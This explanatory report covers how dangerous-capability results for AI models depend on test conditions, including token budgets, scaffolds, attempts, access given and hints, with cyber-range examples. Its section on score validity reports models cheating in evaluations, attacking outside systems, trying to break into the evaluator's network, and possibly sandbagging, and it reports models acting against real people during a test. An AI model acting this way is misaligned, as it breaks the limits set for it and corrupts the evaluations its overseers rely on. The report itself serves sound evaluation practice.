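# Reporting dangerous AI capability results with the conditions they depend on

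## What a dangerous-capability result says and what it leaves out

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Many of these tests concern cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Others look at manipulation, deception, automated AI research, and how far a model can operate without human control. The methods have changed quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked the cyber skills of AI models since 2023, first with questions in a chat window and now with simulated attacks on whole company networks.

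These tests measure a model's potential to cause harm. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing models on this kind of risk, points out that actual harm also depends on where a model runs, what its user intends and what filters screen its output. Potential and actual harm can also change at different rates. In June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that the most capable AI models could transform cyber operations within months. By late September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

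### Who runs the tests and what rests on them

Developers test their own models and publish the results in a system card, which also describes the model's safeguards, measures such as refusals and automatic filters that stop a released model from helping with harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, reports results from the final version of the model with safeguards on, unless it states otherwise. Some of the analyses tied to Anthropic's safety policy use a "helpful only" version with no safeguards, so "the model" can refer to either version within the same document.

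Governments also run tests. The UK's AISI publishes its findings in blog posts and technical papers. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, was called CAISI in July 2026, when the two institutes assessed a Chinese model together in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). By November it was called CAISSI, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described its staff as reporting informally to the White House, which raised concerns about its independence.

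Some evaluators are independent, such as the non-profit METR, which tests what models can do autonomously, sometimes in partnership with developers, as METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains. AISI has argued that outside evaluators can check a company's claims without sharing its interests. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that external evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. They may therefore miss abilities that a developer's own staff would find with more access and time.

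Developers use dangerous-capability results to help decide whether to release a model, add safeguards first, or stop developing it. Many have written safety frameworks that name capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry report from the Frontier Model Forum, gives the example of a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy weapons of mass destruction.

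Such a decision can rest on quite thin evidence. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests "could not rule out" that the models might meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out a danger is weaker evidence than finding one. Some decisions also do not depend on a threshold. Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to restrict Mythos Preview, but the company kept the model from general release, largely because of its cyber skills, and gave selected organisations access for defensive work.

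Public warnings rest on the same kind of evidence. In December 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned all organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. In the United States, Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that a June 2026 order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for that testing in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not check what conditions the tests would set.

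### What the tests look like

The simplest cyber test in wide use is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained security puzzle that the model solves by retrieving a hidden piece of data. A cyber range is a larger test, a simulated computer network in which a model can attempt a whole attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a company network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

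Evaluators cannot let people try to make a real weapon, so they often run an uplift study, which compares what people achieve with and without AI help. The result depends on what the experimenters count as an achievement. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, compares two such results. In one study, non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI made no significant difference to whether people completed the multistage work. A headline about "AI and bioweapons" could cite either result, although the first study measured writing a protocol and the second measured carrying out laboratory work.

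A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. A token budget is the maximum number of tokens (fragments of text, often shorter than a word) that the model may read and write in one attempt. Elicitation is the work an evaluator does to get the model's best performance, through better prompts, more tools, repeated attempts or extra training.

### The conditional form

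Every result from these tests has the same skeleton, whether or not the evaluator writes it out:

> Model M, with setup S, in environment E, reached outcome O at rate R.

M is the exact version tested. S is everything the evaluator gave the model: scaffold, token budget, tools, information and any human help. E is what the model worked against, such as a puzzle or a network, with or without defenders. O is whatever counted as success, and R is how often it happened. In an uplift study, S also includes a person, and it matters a lot who that person is. CSIS argues that the same model creates very different levels of risk when used by a novice, a trained expert or a state programme, because each starts with a different share of the skills, materials and money needed.

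There is a statistical reason to keep all five parts together. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is an inference about ability, resting on assumptions that evaluators usually leave unstated. They offer this more realistic model of a score:

> φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

φᵢ is the observed score on test item i, and θᵢ is the underlying ability the evaluator wants to measure. The next three terms are systematic shifts. The shift s comes from the wording of the item, r from technical settings, and g from the surrounding context, such as the instructions the model receives. Only the last term, εᵢ, is random error. Averaging over many more runs reduces the random error but not a shift that every run shares. A score can therefore have narrow error bars and still be far from what the same model would achieve with, for example, a better scaffold.

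### One score, read in full

AISI's May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave an unusually complete explanation of what a single score means. The score was a "time horizon", which expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its example, AISI estimated that in its own testing setup, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the model would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes and are similar to those in AISI's "narrow cyber suite".

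The number is long out of date. The same post reports that two newer models succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in the suite, which are up to 12 hours long. The form of the sentence is still worth keeping, and the easiest way to see why is to remove parts of it.

Without the model's name, the score becomes a claim about AI in general, which was already false for the newer models in the same post.

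A result reported without its token budget looks like a limit on what the model can do. AISI set a cap of 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time, and it states that this cap understates their ability. On its cyber ranges, it allows up to 100 million tokens.

If a report omits the 80% success rate, some readers will think the model always succeeds on 16-minute tasks, and others will think it never succeeds on longer ones. Even if the report includes the rate, it is an average over tasks, not the model's chance of success on each one. The model may solve some tasks every time and others never. The consequences of failure also vary. One failure in five matters little to an attacker who can retry without penalty, but it matters a lot to one whose first mistake alerts the target.

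"Taking human experts 16 minutes" is perhaps the phrase most likely to be misquoted. If a writer drops "human experts", the sentence seems to describe how long the model worked. The minutes are a rough measure of the tasks' difficulty. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It also notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily finish others that people find hard.

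The last clause, about similarity, limits the claim to self-contained exercises in skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and breaking into web applications. These exercises cover only some of what a real attack requires. Without that clause, a score on them would read as a measure of hacking ability in general.

Even the full sentence leaves out some of the test conditions. "Our testing setup" includes a simple scaffold, which AISI describes elsewhere in the post, and the sentence doesn't mention defenders or safeguards. AISI's error bands don't account for these conditions. AISI calculated the bands by resampling the tasks and runs a thousand times, so they show how much the estimate would vary with different tasks or runs. They can't show the effect of a larger token budget, because every run had the same budget.

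### Conditions that inflate a result and conditions that deflate it

Some test conditions are easier than those a real attacker would face, so the result may overstate the threat. In AISI's cyber ranges, Mythos Preview faced no active defenders, started with network access that a real intruder would first have to gain, and was not penalized for actions that would have set off security alerts. AISI lists these differences in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and concludes that it cannot be sure the model could attack a well-defended system. The benchmark in the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 also makes the task easier, though in a narrower way, by giving the model a vulnerability and measuring whether it can build a working attack from it.

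Other conditions make a test harder than the real-world task, so the result may understate the threat. These include a capped token budget, a simple scaffold, and the absence of human help, since a real attacker can step in when the model gets stuck. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of how scores change with computing power, is a good example of how to disclose such conditions. The study used one simple scaffold and a deliberately plain method, and it says to treat the results as "a conservative lower bound".

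*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that the worst behaviour found in a test is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. Better elicitation might find more. But the result is not a lower bound on damage in the world, where the model may meet defences that the test left out. AISI makes this distinction when it describes Mythos Preview as "at least capable of" attacking "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, once someone has gained access to the network. "At least" allows for the model doing more with a stronger setup, and the rest of the sentence specifies the environment the claim applies to.

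Some test conditions can make a result too high or too low depending on what the reader wants to know. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models beat AISI's hardest cyber range with their cyber safeguards disabled, and it warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. The missing safeguards inflate the result as an estimate of what a member of the public could do with the released product, but they may not inflate it at all as an estimate of what a thief with a stolen copy could do. A test with safeguards on could badly mislead a reader who is asking about the thief, because a refusal would look like an inability.

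A test's conditions can also change while its name stays the same. AISI used to give models internet access in cyber tests, to match the tools an attacker would have. After some models acted against real people during an evaluation, AISI tightened that access, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The change was necessary, but it gives tested models less internet access than a real attacker would have, which may lower their scores.

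There are no grounds for assuming that the two kinds of condition roughly cancel out. A missing defender and a missing 97.5 million tokens are not measured in the same units, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes mapping test results to real-world harm as still difficult. An evaluator can list the conditions, state whether each one probably raises or lowers the result, and include the size of the effect where someone has measured it.

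### Overreaction and underreaction

When a report leaves out the test conditions, readers can misjudge how strong a response the evidence supports. They may overreact if they don't know what made the test easy, or underreact if they don't know what made it hard.

Both errors arise because the reader didn't get facts that the evaluator had. This makes them much easier to prevent than the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe, which arises because nobody has the facts yet. In that dilemma, policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait may leave society exposed.

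Suppose a hospital board reads that an AI model "took over a corporate network in six of ten attempts". The same week, the board shuts off remote access for all its doctors, using money set aside for security monitoring. According to the report, which the board never saw, the model had started inside the network and nobody was watching for intruders. The board has therefore taken money from a defense that the test network lacked.

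Suppose the head of security at a small bank reads that a model "can only manage 16-minute hacking tasks" and postpones a round of software updates until the following year. The test behind that claim capped the model at 2.5 million tokens. That winter, a group breaks into the bank using the same model, but allows it 100 million tokens and has a person help when it gets stuck.

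## Model version, scaffold, compute and number of attempts

A model's score on the same task can vary greatly with the model version, scaffold, token budget and number of attempts the evaluator chooses. Any one of these choices can change the score, sometimes by more than the gap between two competing models.

### Two versions under one name

In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The model completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. It could not finish Cooling Tower, a second range that simulates an attack on an industrial control system. A month later AISI published results for a newer checkpoint (a copy of the model saved later in its development), which was also called Mythos Preview. The newer checkpoint solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

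The shared name caused confusion. Some people argued that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had also solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traced part of the dispute to the two versions. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5, but the later one, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April, was much stronger. Pooling about fifteen cyber benchmarks, Epoch AI estimated that the later version was roughly 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

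A report can prevent this by giving the checkpoint's date or identifier and saying whether it is the version people can use. News coverage can do the same. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reported that AISI had tested a pre-release version and gave the dates of the testing.

### Token budgets

AISI sets a limit of 2.5 million tokens for its time horizons, 50 million for its harder capture-the-flag tasks and 100 million for its ranges.

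The lowest limit keeps results comparable over time, and AISI could not calculate time horizons without it. To estimate one, AISI fits a curve to the model's success rate against the time each task takes a human expert, then finds the task length at which success drops to 80%. This works only if the model fails enough tasks. If it solves nearly everything, as happens when AISI removes the limit, the curve never drops that far and AISI cannot estimate a time horizon. Even with the limit, the best models are close to that point. GPT-5.5 fell short on only one of the six longest tasks, and it solved that task every time once AISI lifted the limit.

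A low token limit can greatly reduce the measured result. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon of the best models about sevenfold, from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure probably depends partly on extrapolation, because the longest task AISI described in May takes 12 hours.

The token cap also affects estimates of how fast capabilities are improving. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon at 2.5 million tokens had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Dropping any single model from the data kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Raising the cap to 50 million tokens had a larger effect. For models released over the past year, it made the trend about 60% steeper, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third.

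Low token limits distort results most on long tasks. AISI found that when a task takes a person twice as long, a model needs roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off long tasks without affecting short ones. No model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 2.5 million, every model would have failed, and a reader might have concluded that AI could not take over a corporate network.

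Newer models also make better use of extra tokens, so a low token cap can understate the gap between a strong model and a weaker one. AISI compared models with freely downloadable weights against the leading closed models, giving each model five attempts at 70 tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Because AISI stated those conditions, readers can see that the gap might have been wider with a larger token budget.

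It is unclear where the gains from larger token budgets stop. AISI and the security firm Irregular found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate (AISI, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*). Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. On the ranges, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no observed plateau. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint was still improving at 100 million tokens. The newer checkpoint levelled off on The Last Ones before that point, at a high average number of steps, so the budget probably limited its result of 6 of 10 less than it limited the first checkpoint's 3 of 10.

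An ordinary criminal could afford these budgets. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost under $60. Irregular suggests reporting the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. As the token budget grows, this figure tends to fall at first because more attempts succeed, then rise because the extra tokens go to attempts that would fail anyway.

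### More compute on seven benchmarks

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (AISI, June 2026) tested the effect more widely. AISI ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, and added its existing data from a set of capture-the-flag tasks and The Last Ones. They raised the token budgets, let models summarise their earlier work when they ran short of space, and let them submit up to 999 answers per attempt. Each model made ten attempts at each task in the five benchmarks. In half of those attempts, the model learned whether each answer was right.

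| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
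| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because they are measured from the large budgets evaluators already give those tests. AISI reports a rise of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when measured from 1 million tokens to 10 million, so the same data can show a small or a large gain from compute depending on the starting budget.

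On HealthBench, by contrast, a compute budget about 600 times larger barely improved results. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. Hacking fits that description, and on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit.

Feedback can affect a model's score as much as the number of tokens it uses. On Humanity's Last Exam, answering repeatedly raised the score by 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it wasn't. AISI gave this feedback throughout its cyber tests, which is fairly realistic because an intruder can usually see whether a break-in worked. It would be much less realistic in a test of written weapons knowledge, because outside the test nobody would mark the answers.

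The researchers recommend publishing a curve of success against tokens instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising where it ends, the reader knows the test stopped before the model reached its highest success rate.

### How much the scaffold adds

Measurements of the scaffold's effect disagree, and most of them come from coding or general office tasks, not hacking.

At the high end, Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve web searches and files. Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder tasks varied by 28 percentage points across scaffolds when Starace excluded runs spoiled by a software defect, and by 14 when those runs counted as failures. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 6 points. Tools may also explain part of the Opus gap, because its weakest scaffold had different tools from the other two.

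Starace's controlled experiment contradicted his prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. Coding results collected in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) do fit the prediction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while the newer Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. But that comparison combines two newer models and, unlike Starace's experiment, was not controlled, so it would be unwise to assume that scaffold dependence will fade as models improve.

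The same scaffold can raise a model's score on one set of tasks but not on another. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. ("Harness" is another word for scaffold.) METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code on METR's own tasks and found no gain over a very simple loop. Claude Code did better in 50.7% of resampled comparisons. The METR report notes that people mostly use such tools interactively, checking in during the work. GPT-5, running in OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, sometimes ended by offering further help even though there was no user.

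In two other coding experiments, the scaffold had a small effect on success rates but a large effect on token use. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks. Success rates differed by 0 to 8 points, mostly within the noise, but one scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. Some of that difference may come from how each scaffold counts tokens. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, but Kimi K3 needed twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

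Those cost differences matter for dangerous-capability tests because such tests usually cap tokens. A scaffold that uses more tokens for the same work would reach the cap sooner and score lower. A report therefore needs to state the scaffold and the token budget together.

There is less evidence specific to hacking. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) examines whether different scaffolds running the same model solve different challenges, and concludes that combining scaffolds works best. If that holds up, a test with one scaffold understates what an attacker could do by switching between several. AISI's simple scaffold might lower a model's score by a few points or by more than twenty, and an evaluator can find out only by rerunning at least part of the test with another scaffold.

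### One attempt or many

Suppose a model has probability p of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails all k of them with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success, written pass@k, is everything else:

> pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The first Mythos Preview checkpoint succeeded in 30% of its attempts at The Last Ones. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. One report could therefore correctly give the model's success rate as 30% and another as 97%, if the first meant a single attempt and the second meant ten.

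The formula works for a single task but can be badly wrong when applied to an average over many tasks. If a model always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest, its average success rate is 30%, and its pass@10 is also 30% because retrying never helps.

Developers and governments count attempts differently, as Epoch AI found when it tried to combine their results. AISI's figures are averages over single attempts. OpenAI reports pass@12 on its hardest capture-the-flag tasks, based on 16 attempts at each, and pass@16 on its internal cyber ranges. Anthropic uses pass@8 on a benchmark of flawed financial contracts. These figures can't be compared directly, because a model that succeeds once in twenty attempts scores 5% by AISI's method, 46% by pass@12 and 56% by pass@16.

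The right measure depends on whether the attacker gets more than one try at the same target. The single-attempt rate suits an intruder on a guarded network. It also suits a criminal who tries a thousand companies once each, since a 5% rate would mean about fifty break-ins. Pass@12 or pass@16 suits someone who can keep trying in private, such as a hacker looking for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer. These two measures assume that the attacker can tell which attempt worked, which is usually easy with a break-in but much harder with a written plan for making a weapon.

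More attempts also cost more, and the same money could buy one longer attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* tested splitting a fixed total budget into ten shorter attempts. The average success rate rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath, where the newest models did worse with the split budget. On The Last Ones, splitting 100 million tokens into ten attempts of 10 million would probably have left every attempt unfinished, since no model had finished the range on less than 30 million.

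### What ten attempts can show

A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with a result. It works well for small samples, such as ten attempts, and for perfect scores.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early Mythos Preview, The Last Ones: 3 of 10 | 30% | 11–60% |
| Newer Mythos Preview, The Last Ones: 6 of 10 | 60% | 31–83% |
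| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy: 12 of 12 | 100% | 76–100% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy: 11 of 11 | 100% | 74–100% |
| Any model that fails every time: 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–28% |

The two Mythos Preview checkpoints' intervals on The Last Ones overlap a lot, so that benchmark alone would not show that the newer checkpoint was better. That conclusion also depends on the results from Cooling Tower and the other benchmarks.

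A model that succeeds in 12 out of 12 attempts could still fail about one time in five. Ten failures in ten attempts also don't show that a model cannot do a task. If its true success rate were 28%, an attacker with ten tries would succeed at least once 96% of the time. The same uncertainty affects pass@k. If the true rate could be anywhere between 11% and 60%, the 97% from the worked example becomes a range from about 68% to nearly 100%.

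GPT-6 Astra's 11 out of 11 covers only the runs that finished, as Constantin notes, and AISI likewise refers to "every completed run". An unfinished run should probably count against the model if it stopped because the model got lost, but not if it stopped because a server crashed. A report should give the number of runs started, the number excluded and the reasons for excluding them.

### Whether the score is the model's real best

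A model can score above its real ability if it has already seen the answers. Evaluators call this contamination, and it particularly affects public benchmarks because their contents can end up in training data. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known software flaws. *Path to Astra* explains that OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it then built a new set from 20 more recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set, and it found and used two flaws that it can't have memorised from published reports, because nobody had reported them before. The results on the new set are better evidence of Astra's ability than its ExploitBench score.

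A model can also appear to succeed at a task by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked for cheating attempted it at least some of the time. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers outside the exercise, or probed the testing software for the answer. When AISI accidentally made one task impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, and the attempt set off a security alert. That behaviour is worrying, but it would not be evidence that the model could solve the task.

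AISI reads transcripts, the logs of what a model wrote and did, before it publishes a capability result. To the best of its knowledge, none of its published results includes a successful cheat. It also uses another AI model to search for cheating on a larger scale, but warns that this monitor may miss cases. Asking the tested model about cheating is not enough, because models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it.

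That last finding also weakens the defence against the opposite problem, a model that deliberately does worse than it can. Such a model might look safe enough to release with lighter safeguards. A model that suspects it is being tested might also hold back in ways it wouldn't elsewhere. In either case, a dangerous ability would look smaller than it is, and more attempts or tokens might not reveal it. METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max drew on test scores, the model's reasoning, and OpenAI's statements about training and elicitation. The reasoning and the statements both help, but a model need not write down its reasons, and the statements come from the company whose model is being tested.

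A pass rate also can't show whether an evaluator failed to elicit a cooperative model's full capability, as AISI points out in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. Transcripts can help here too, for example by showing that a model kept failing because a tool was broken.

A report should say which of these problems the evaluator looked for, how, and what turned up. It should also say what nobody checked, because readers tend to take silence as a clean result. An invented example shows how little space this takes:

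> We read the transcripts of all 20 runs. In two of them the model found the answer online, and we counted both as failures. The vulnerabilities became public after the model's training data cutoff. In three runs the model wrote that it might be in a test, and it solved the task in two of those. We reran five tasks with a second scaffold and saw no improvement. We did not test for deliberate underperformance.

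## Access, credentials, information and permissions given to the model

Evaluators usually begin a cyber test by giving the model something that many real attackers would have to get for themselves, such as a position inside the network or a description of the flaw to attack. The result then applies only to attackers who have the same thing or can get it.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* notes that The Last Ones and Cooling Tower test what a model can do after gaining initial access (a foothold inside the target network). A dishonest employee already has that foothold, so the test starts about where they would. An outsider has to break in first. If outsiders succeed one time in ten, a model that takes over the network in 60% of attempts from inside would do so in only 6% of attempts from outside. An evaluator can also supply a foothold by accident,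 as happened in AISI's Zero Energy range.

| What the evaluator supplies | Who already has it | What it costs anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| A position inside the network | Employees, contractors, intruders who are already in | A successful break-in, or payment to someone who has made one |
| Working credentials | The account's owner, and often the network's administrators | Theft, deception or purchase, with the risk that the owner changes the password |
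| Source code | The software's maker, or everyone if the code is open | Theft, or slower work on the finished program |
| A description of the flaw | Everyone once it is public; until then, its finder and whoever the finder told | Skilled research, which may find nothing |
| Hints about where to look | People who know the system well | Time spent exploring, which can alert defenders |
| Internet access | Almost every attacker | Almost nothing |
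| Freedom from safeguards | The developer's staff, approved testers, a thief with a copy of the model | Depends on how well the safeguards hold, which needs its own test |

How hard credentials are to get depends heavily on the target. A password for a power company's control room is much harder to get than one for a small online shop, although both are "credentials". A report should therefore describe the specific item the model was given, including what the account could do, and not only its category.

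Information can also become easier to get over time. When a software maker announces a flaw and releases a fix, anyone can read the description of the flaw, including people who want to attack those who haven't installed the fix. A test that gives the model this description is fairly realistic for that situation. Its results can help an organisation decide how quickly to install updates, but they are much less useful for judging the danger from flaws that nobody has announced.

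### What five benchmarks supply

An appendix to Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview describes the benchmarks the review pooled. Five of them show how much starting conditions can differ between tests all listed under the heading "cyber".

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the model starts with | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench, as OpenAI runs it | 34 web applications | No description of the flaw and no source code | Any one of eight outcomes, such as reading files or gaining higher privileges |
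| SCONE-Bench | 405 financial contracts | The contract's code, but the model must find the flaw | Exploiting the contract |
| CyberGym | 1,507 past flaws | A description of the flaw | Crashing the program |
| ExploitBench | 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine used in Chrome | A description of the flaw, with standard protections on | Up to 16 levels of control, ending in running the attacker's code |
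| ExploitGym | 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs | A description of the flaw, with standard protections off | Running the attacker's code |

A model that scored 50% on CVE-Bench would have found flaws as well as exploited them, while one that scored 50% on CyberGym would have crashed programs after being told what was wrong with them. A crash is at most an early step towards taking control of a program.

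Because of this difference, the seven-month lead that Epoch AI estimated for Mythos Preview is mostly evidence of skill at building attacks from known flaws, which is what the pooled benchmarks mainly measure. Epoch AI found the evidence on discovering flaws much less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record in May 2026 was 262% above its 2025 baseline. But Anthropic's programme for securing important software came with up to $100 million in credits, so some of the rise may reflect more searching rather than a more capable model. On curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms.

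Epoch AI also cites a claim by the security startup AISLE that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. To weigh that claim, a reader needs to know how much code the small models had to search, because recognising a flaw in a page of code that someone has already picked out is much easier than finding it in a million lines.

Results also depend on whether the target's security protections are on. Modern systems have built-in features that make it harder to turn a software bug into control of a computer. With those features off, as in ExploitGym, a model can succeed with an attack that would fail on a normally configured machine. ExploitBench is more realistic in this respect, but it uses flaws already known or strongly suspected to let an attacker run code, which also makes success more likely.

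ExploitBench and ExploitGym use different flaws and different scoring, so the difference between a model's scores on them does not measure the effect of the protections. To measure that effect, an evaluator would have to run the same model on the same flaws with the protections on and then off.

### When some of the tasks are impossible

ExploitGym includes flaws that can't lead to the result its tasks require, which is running code on the target. Its creators told Epoch AI privately that they think only 60–70% of the 898 flaws would let an attacker do this, even with the standard protections off. If they are right, a perfect model would score only 60–70%, and a reader who assumed every task was solvable would think it had failed on about a third of them.

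If a model succeeds on 300 of the 898 flaws, its success rate is 33%. Counting only exploitable flaws, the rate is 48% if 70% of the flaws are exploitable and 56% if 60% are. The first figure is useful for estimating how often a flaw like these would lead to a working attack, and the other two for estimating how much room the model has left to improve. Epoch AI used a ceiling of 65%, or about 584 flaws, and found that its overall results barely changed with any ceiling of 50% or more.

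The ceiling also depends on the other conditions. The 60–70% estimate applies with protections off, and turning them on would probably make some of those flaws unusable. An evaluator who did that would need a new estimate of how many tasks were possible.

CyberGym has a smaller version of the same problem. Epoch AI judged about 5% of the benchmark's flaw descriptions too vague to identify the right flaw, so it treated 95% as a perfect score. It suspects the true ceiling is lower, because the instructions don't make very clear that only a crash from the described flaw counts. According to Anthropic, leading models crash the program more than 95% of the time when crashes from any flaw are counted. Some of the recorded failures may therefore be successful attacks on the wrong flaw.

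In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested each task before including it in their benchmark, RangeBench, to exclude impossible ones. They built 1,840 small networks, each requiring three break-ins in a row, and gave an AI agent instructions for every break-in. They kept the 1,148 networks in which the agent completed the whole attack. Every task in RangeBench therefore has at least one known solution, but an agent's failure doesn't prove a network impossible. When a stronger model retried 150 of the rejected networks with the same instructions, it completed 12. RangeBench has probably lost some of its hardest solvable tasks, which would make scores a little too high.

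### How much hints change the result

RangeBench also shows how much a model's success depends on what it knows at the start. Jiang and colleagues tested four models at three levels of information. At the lowest level, the model received only a goal and an address through which to enter the network. At the next level, it also received a map of the network. At the highest level, it also learned which services to attack and their known flaws, and received any credentials it needed.

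| Model | Address and goal | Map added | Services, flaws and credentials added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 15.4% | 20.1% | 55.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.1% | 11.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.5% | 6.6% | 23.5% |

The weakest model with full information did better than the strongest model with only an address and a goal. If two reports used different levels of information and didn't state them, a reader could easily rank the models in the wrong order.

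How large the effect looks also depends on whether a report gives it in percentage points or as a ratio. Full information raised Kimi K3's success rate by more percentage points than GPT-5.6 Luna's (40 against 19), but it multiplied Luna's rate by more (5.2 against 3.6). Publishing the success rates with and without full information avoids this ambiguity.

The map made little difference, and most of the gain came at the last level. That level combines several kinds of help, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the credentials from the effect of naming the flaws. Jiang and colleagues also point out that the models may have learned about some of these public flaws in training. In that case, naming a flaw would help partly by prompting the model to recall what it had learned.

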